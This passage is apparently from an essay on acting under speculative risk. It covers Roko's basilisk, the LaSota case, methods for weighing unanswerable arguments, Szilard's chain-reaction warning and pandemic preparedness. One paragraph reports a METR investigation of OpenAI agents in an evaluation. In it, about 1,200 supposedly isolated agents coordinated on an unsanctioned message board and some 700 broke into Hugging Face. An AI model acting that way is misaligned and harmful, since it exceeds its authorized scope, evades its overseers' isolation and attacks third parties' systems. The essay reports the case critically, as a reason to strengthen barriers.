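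The table's weakest assumption is that $1 billion averts 1 per cent of the risk. Experts have answered many surveys about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but much less is known about how far any particular programme would reduce the chance of one. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent, every cost in the last column rises a hundredfold. Regulators might still approve the programme, but a donor comparing charities should choose bed nets at all three probabilities, unless she also counts future people. If the programme increases the risk, as people worried about cluelessness suggest it might, then on this calculation it should not be funded. A policy with serious drawbacks, such as banning a useful kind of AI model, needs better evidence of how far it would reduce the risk than a modest research grant does.

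Evidence about how AI agents behave can help with some of these questions, but only if it concerns the relevant behaviour. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", published in August 2026 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes one of several documented cases of agents exceeding their authorized scope. During a cybersecurity evaluation that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation would score them. This is good evidence that agents can coordinate and ignore boundaries while pursuing a present task, and a reason to improve the barriers around them. It doesn't measure the chance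 of human extinction. It also doesn't support Roko's basilisk, because no one has observed an AI system punishing people for having failed to help create it, and breaking into a company's computers to learn about a test doesn't indicate that an agent would.

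## Practical costs and working rules

An uncertain estimate may justify a research grant, but it is a poor reason to hand over one's income or lie awake. The practical objection is that acting on a speculative scenario, or dwelling on it, takes away a person's money or peace of mind whether or not the scenario is true. She will meet many arguments of this kind and won't be able to refute them all. If 20 of them each called for 10 per cent of her income, she would owe twice what she earns. She therefore needs a policy for dealing with such arguments that takes these losses into account.

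None of this is evidence that a scenario is false. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may not sleep for a week, but that has no bearing on whether she has cancer.

The objection also fails against a determined Pascalian, who can answer any added drawback of complying by positing a worse punishment for refusing. The drawbacks are enough to decide against complying only if the stakes are limited or there is no reason to think that complying helps.

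Dwelling on a scenario is much harder to defend than acting on it. Worrying about a future AI for a year doesn't change what the AI will do, so it harms the person worrying and has no benefit, however likely the scenario is. Unfortunately, people can't stop worrying just because they see that it is useless.

### The nightmares and the ban

Roko anticipated the reply that nobody would take the threat seriously enough to act on it. According to LessWrong, he answered that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had been so worried that they had "terrible nightmares". That person has stayed anonymous. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* had the impression of a man inclined to anxiety and obsession.

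Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for about five years. He didn't want more people to have nightmares, and he feared somebody might find a version of the argument that worked. He was also outraged that Roko had publicly posted an idea that Roko himself believed could get its readers tortured.

Yudkowsky regarded the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that harms people who learn it. The word "basilisk" comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that harms anyone who sees it. He later explained that because there was no upside to reading about Roko's basilisk, its probability of being true was "irrelevant". One can write his reasoning as

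value of publishing = benefit − (probability that the idea is dangerous × harm)

If publishing has no benefit, any chance of harm makes it a mistake. As in Pascal's reasoning, nobody has to estimate the probability, but Yudkowsky's conclusion looks much easier to follow, since keeping quiet usually means giving up very little.

Whether the benefit was zero is debatable. Roko thought he had found a dangerous flaw in a proposed AI design. One commenter on *A few misconceptions* argued that an AI safety forum was the right place to discuss such a flaw, because anyone who might build the AI needed to know about it. Another replied that if the danger was real, Roko should have raised it privately first, and if it wasn't, the argument was too weak to matter. The first commenter answered that no private channel reached everyone who might build an AI.

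The more serious mistake was to assume that a ban would reduce the number of people who heard the idea, when in fact the ban increased it. LessWrong's users couldn't explain on their own site why they rejected the argument, so for several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about it, and its editors misunderstood what Roko had been arguing for. In 2014 *Slate* published an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". If a ban makes ten times as many people hear an idea, it multiplies the expected harm by ten, however small the probability that the idea is dangerous.

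As a commenter pointed out, nobody hears about the bans that work, so this case doesn't show that bans usually fail. He said that a program on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had announced his ban in capital letters. LessWrong's own article quotes advice from a paper on information hazards that it is often best not to respond.

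### How many people suffered

Very little is known about how many people the basilisk has distressed. The Nation (2025) describes it as traumatizing for "many Rationalists", members of the community that grew up around LessWrong. Gwern, a longtime user of the site, reported that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously, and found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected without knowing any such people.

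Nobody seems to have counted how many people the basilisk has seriously distressed. The ban on discussing it made it hard for frightened people to come forward, and some may have been too embarrassed to do so. But people who read about it and soon forget it have no reason to write about it, so online discussions overrepresent those who are troubled. It seems likely that some readers have suffered badly but most haven't. Even a few cases are a reason not to push the story on anxious people, but they can't support claims about a whole community.

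### The LaSota case

The best-known case is the hardest to interpret. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved in rationalist circles, was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She had written that she came to believe a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, since LaSota feared punishment for helping.

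Outsiders call LaSota's associates the Zizians. In February 2026, The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that investigators had linked the group to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont between 2022 and 2025. The dead included a US Border Patrol agent and two people from the group. Seven members were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. That June, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged one member with killing her parents, as Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. LaSota does not face charges over any of the deaths, according to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. She has pleaded not guilty to federal charges of illegally possessing guns and ammunition.

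These are allegations, and even convictions would not show that the basilisk caused the violence. The Independent reports that members shared radical beliefs about animal rights, veganism and gender identity as well as AI, and one of the dead was a landlord whom members had allegedly attacked before. Many people have read about the basilisk without joining such a group.

The case does show a risk that calculations can easily omit. *The Nation* says LaSota believed that the greater good could excuse violence. Someone who believes that and also thinks the stakes are practically unlimited has no obvious point at which to stop. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, told the *New York Times* that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death already goes part of the way toward the dynamics of a doomsday cult. She is worried about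 a way of thinking, and people can think this way even about a real danger.

### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler, in "Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?" (2018), treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, in which people's commitments take a religious form even if they don't regard them as religious. The basilisk has godlike powers, judges people by how they treated it before they had any proof that it existed, and can punish them after they die. Roko's exemption for people who had never thought about the problem resembles the Christian view that people aren't to blame for rejecting a gospel they never heard.

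Singler's approach helps explain why the basilisk can harm a person in ways beyond the money she gives. A religious commitment can affect what she feels guilty about, whom she trusts and how she spends her evenings. If the basilisk plays a similar part in her life, refuting one premise may bring her little relief.

In SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), Harvard chaplain Greg Epstein draws a harsher comparison, to cultish religions that get people to ignore common sense about present problems and concentrate on "some fantastical future". This is a fair warning about neglecting the present, but it doesn't show whether a forecast is true. If an engineer predicts a flood, people downstream have good reason to check the river, even though religious prophets have predicted floods too.

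### Weighing several lines of argument

People who can't refute every argument need rules for deciding which to act on. Karnofsky proposed one approach in "Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking" (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes her best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows. The calculation for the donor's long shot is an example.

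In cluster thinking, a person considers a decision from several separate points of view, works out what each implies she should do, and weighs these conclusions by how reliable they are. A calculation may favour a long-shot project, but similar projects may have failed, people who know the field may be unimpressed, and there may be no way to find out whether the project is working.

The important difference is that this approach limits the influence of an unreliable argument, however extreme its conclusion. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The mugger therefore gains nothing by raising his offer. Limiting an argument's influence has much the same purpose as shrinking a noisy estimate, but it doesn't require a formula or a numerical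 prior.

Karnofsky argues that a chain of reasoning can go badly wrong because of one mistaken or missing link, while several independent lines are less likely to go wrong in the same direction. He still values sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, because people have to state their assumptions, which lets others find the errors.

Cluster thinking has its own weaknesses. Nobody can say exactly how much weight each point of view deserves, so a person can choose weights that favor what she already wanted to do. Her points of view may also not be independent. Three of them, for example, may come from the same group of friends. And if one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, treating it as only ten times as promising will waste a great opportunity.

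### Arguments that seem unanswerable

In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2019), Scott Alexander defends a blunter rule of mostly going along with the experts in fields he doesn't know well. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes involving the planet Venus. Alexander found the books convincing, then found the critics convincing, then Velikovsky's defenders. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose books were about as persuasive and contradicted one another. He concluded that in an unfamiliar field, his own sense that an argument is sound is worth very little.

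It can be sensible not to believe an argument even when you can't find a flaw in it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone comes across 1,000 startling arguments, of which ten are sound. She can't find a flaw in the ten sound arguments, or in 198 (20 per cent) of the 990 unsound ones. Only ten of the 208 arguments she can't answer are sound, so failing to find a flaw should raise her confidence in an argument from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is still far too low to justify believing it.

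But a 5 per cent chance of disaster is worth taking seriously. The calculation gives her a reason to remain unconvinced, and perhaps to ask somebody who knows more, but not to forget the matter. Whether she should forget it depends on what she would have to give up to act and whether acting would help. Going along with the experts is also harder when they disagree and the subject is as new as the behaviour of superintelligent AI.

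Alexander is glad that some people don't follow his rule. He says they are more likely to end up as cranks or even terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

### Budgets and tests

A person can also decide in advance how much she will spend on speculative causes. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy took a similar approach. In "Worldview Diversification" (2016), Karnofsky explained that it would put substantial resources behind each of several worldviews it found plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that scored highest in a calculation. One reason was that the first few million dollars spent on a neglected cause usually achieve more than the next few.

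For an individual, the main advantage of a budget is that it limits the damage if she is wrong. Someone who sets aside 2 per cent of her income can't lose more than that, however many frightening stories she hears. People who want the money still have an incentive to exaggerate, because they are competing for a share of it. She therefore needs to choose among them by something other than the size of their claims, such as whether they can show any results.

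That is a reason to prefer projects that produce information early. Suppose a programme would cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $500 million if it worked, but has only one chance in ten of working. Its expected value is

0.1 × $500 million − $100 million = −$50 million

Now suppose a $5 million trial would reliably show whether the programme works. If it does, which happens one time in ten, she goes ahead and gains $400 million. Otherwise she stops. The expected value of starting with the trial is

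0.1 × $400 million − $5 million = $35 million

A programme that isn't worth funding may still be worth testing. Testing doesn't help with the donor's long shot, which no affordable test could check. A strict rule of funding only what people can test would also exclude work on some real dangers, such as a catastrophe that comes without warning.

### A warning that experts dismissed

The main reply to these rules is that they would have led people to ignore some warnings that proved right. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way it might be done. If a neutron could split an atom that then released two neutrons, the reaction would multiply.

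Szilard saw that this might lead to bombs. He filed a patent in 1934 and tried to have it kept secret. The British War Office saw no need for secrecy, though the Admiralty later agreed to it. A sensible official following the rules above would have ignored him in 1934. Nobody knew of an element that would sustain the reaction, the greatest expert in the field had ridiculed the general idea, and the claimed stakes were enormous. Szilard himself nearly gave up, because the elements he suspected didn't work.

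In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium. Early the next year Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons in an experiment at Columbia University, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Six years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs.

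So deferring to experts can be a serious mistake. But people remember Szilard because he was right, and have forgotten most of the inventors who offered the War Office weapons that didn't work, so his success can't show how often such warnings are true. The other rules would also have handled his case better than deference. A small budget for unlikely ideas would have paid for his early experiments, and a preference for tests would have favoured them, because a few thousand dollars could show whether the essential step was possible.

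### A mugger, the basilisk and the next pandemic

The same five questions give quite different answers for Bostrom's mugger, Roko's basilisk and preparing for a pandemic.

| | The mugger | The basilisk | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the evidence? | his word | a chain of argument | past pandemics and known viruses |
| Does acting make a difference? | only if he has magical powers and keeps his promise | unknown, and it may make things worse | probably, though by an uncertain amount |
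| Does the choice depend on a tiny probability? | yes | yes at 10⁻¹⁵, but not at Roko's 1 in 500 | no |
| Who gains if people comply? | the mugger | the AI, if it exists, and perhaps people who build AI | the public, but also drug companies and health agencies |
| Is there early feedback? | none of any use | none | drills, trials and smaller outbreaks |

The mugger's offer does badly on every question. Pascal will soon find out whether he has been paid, but even that feedback is of little use. He already expects to get nothing, so getting nothing will hardly change his mind about the next mugger.

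The basilisk does worst on how much difference an action makes and on feedback. LaSota's fear shows how easily someone can imagine being punished for helping. A person who complied would get no sign, before the AI existed, that her sacrifice was working. Setting a budget wouldn't help her choose what to fund, because she can't tell which spending would make her safer.

Preparing for pandemics is speculative too, in the sense that nobody knows which disease will come next or when. But the evidence is of a different kind. Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021, from four centuries of epidemics, that the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 is about 2 per cent in any year. The World Health Organization put the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million. Suppose that $1 billion a year would reduce the toll of such a pandemic by 1 per cent. The expected saving is

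0.02 × 15 million × 0.01 = 3,000 lives a year

at about $330,000 each. If the true probability is ten times lower, the cost rises to about $3.3 million a life, which is still within what American regulators commonly accept. The decision survives a large error in the probability, and it doesn't rely on any future generations. The assumed 1 per cent reduction is less certain, and some preparations could do harm. An experiment that makes a virus more infectious in order to study it might start the pandemic it was meant to prevent.

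Some people also profit from fear of a pandemic. After the 2009 swine flu proved milder than many had feared, critics in the Council of Europe accused health authorities of exaggerating the danger and asked how much drug companies had influenced them. That question was reasonable, but planners also learned from the outbreak that manufacturers needed a faster way to make vaccine, because most of the US supply arrived after infections had peaked.
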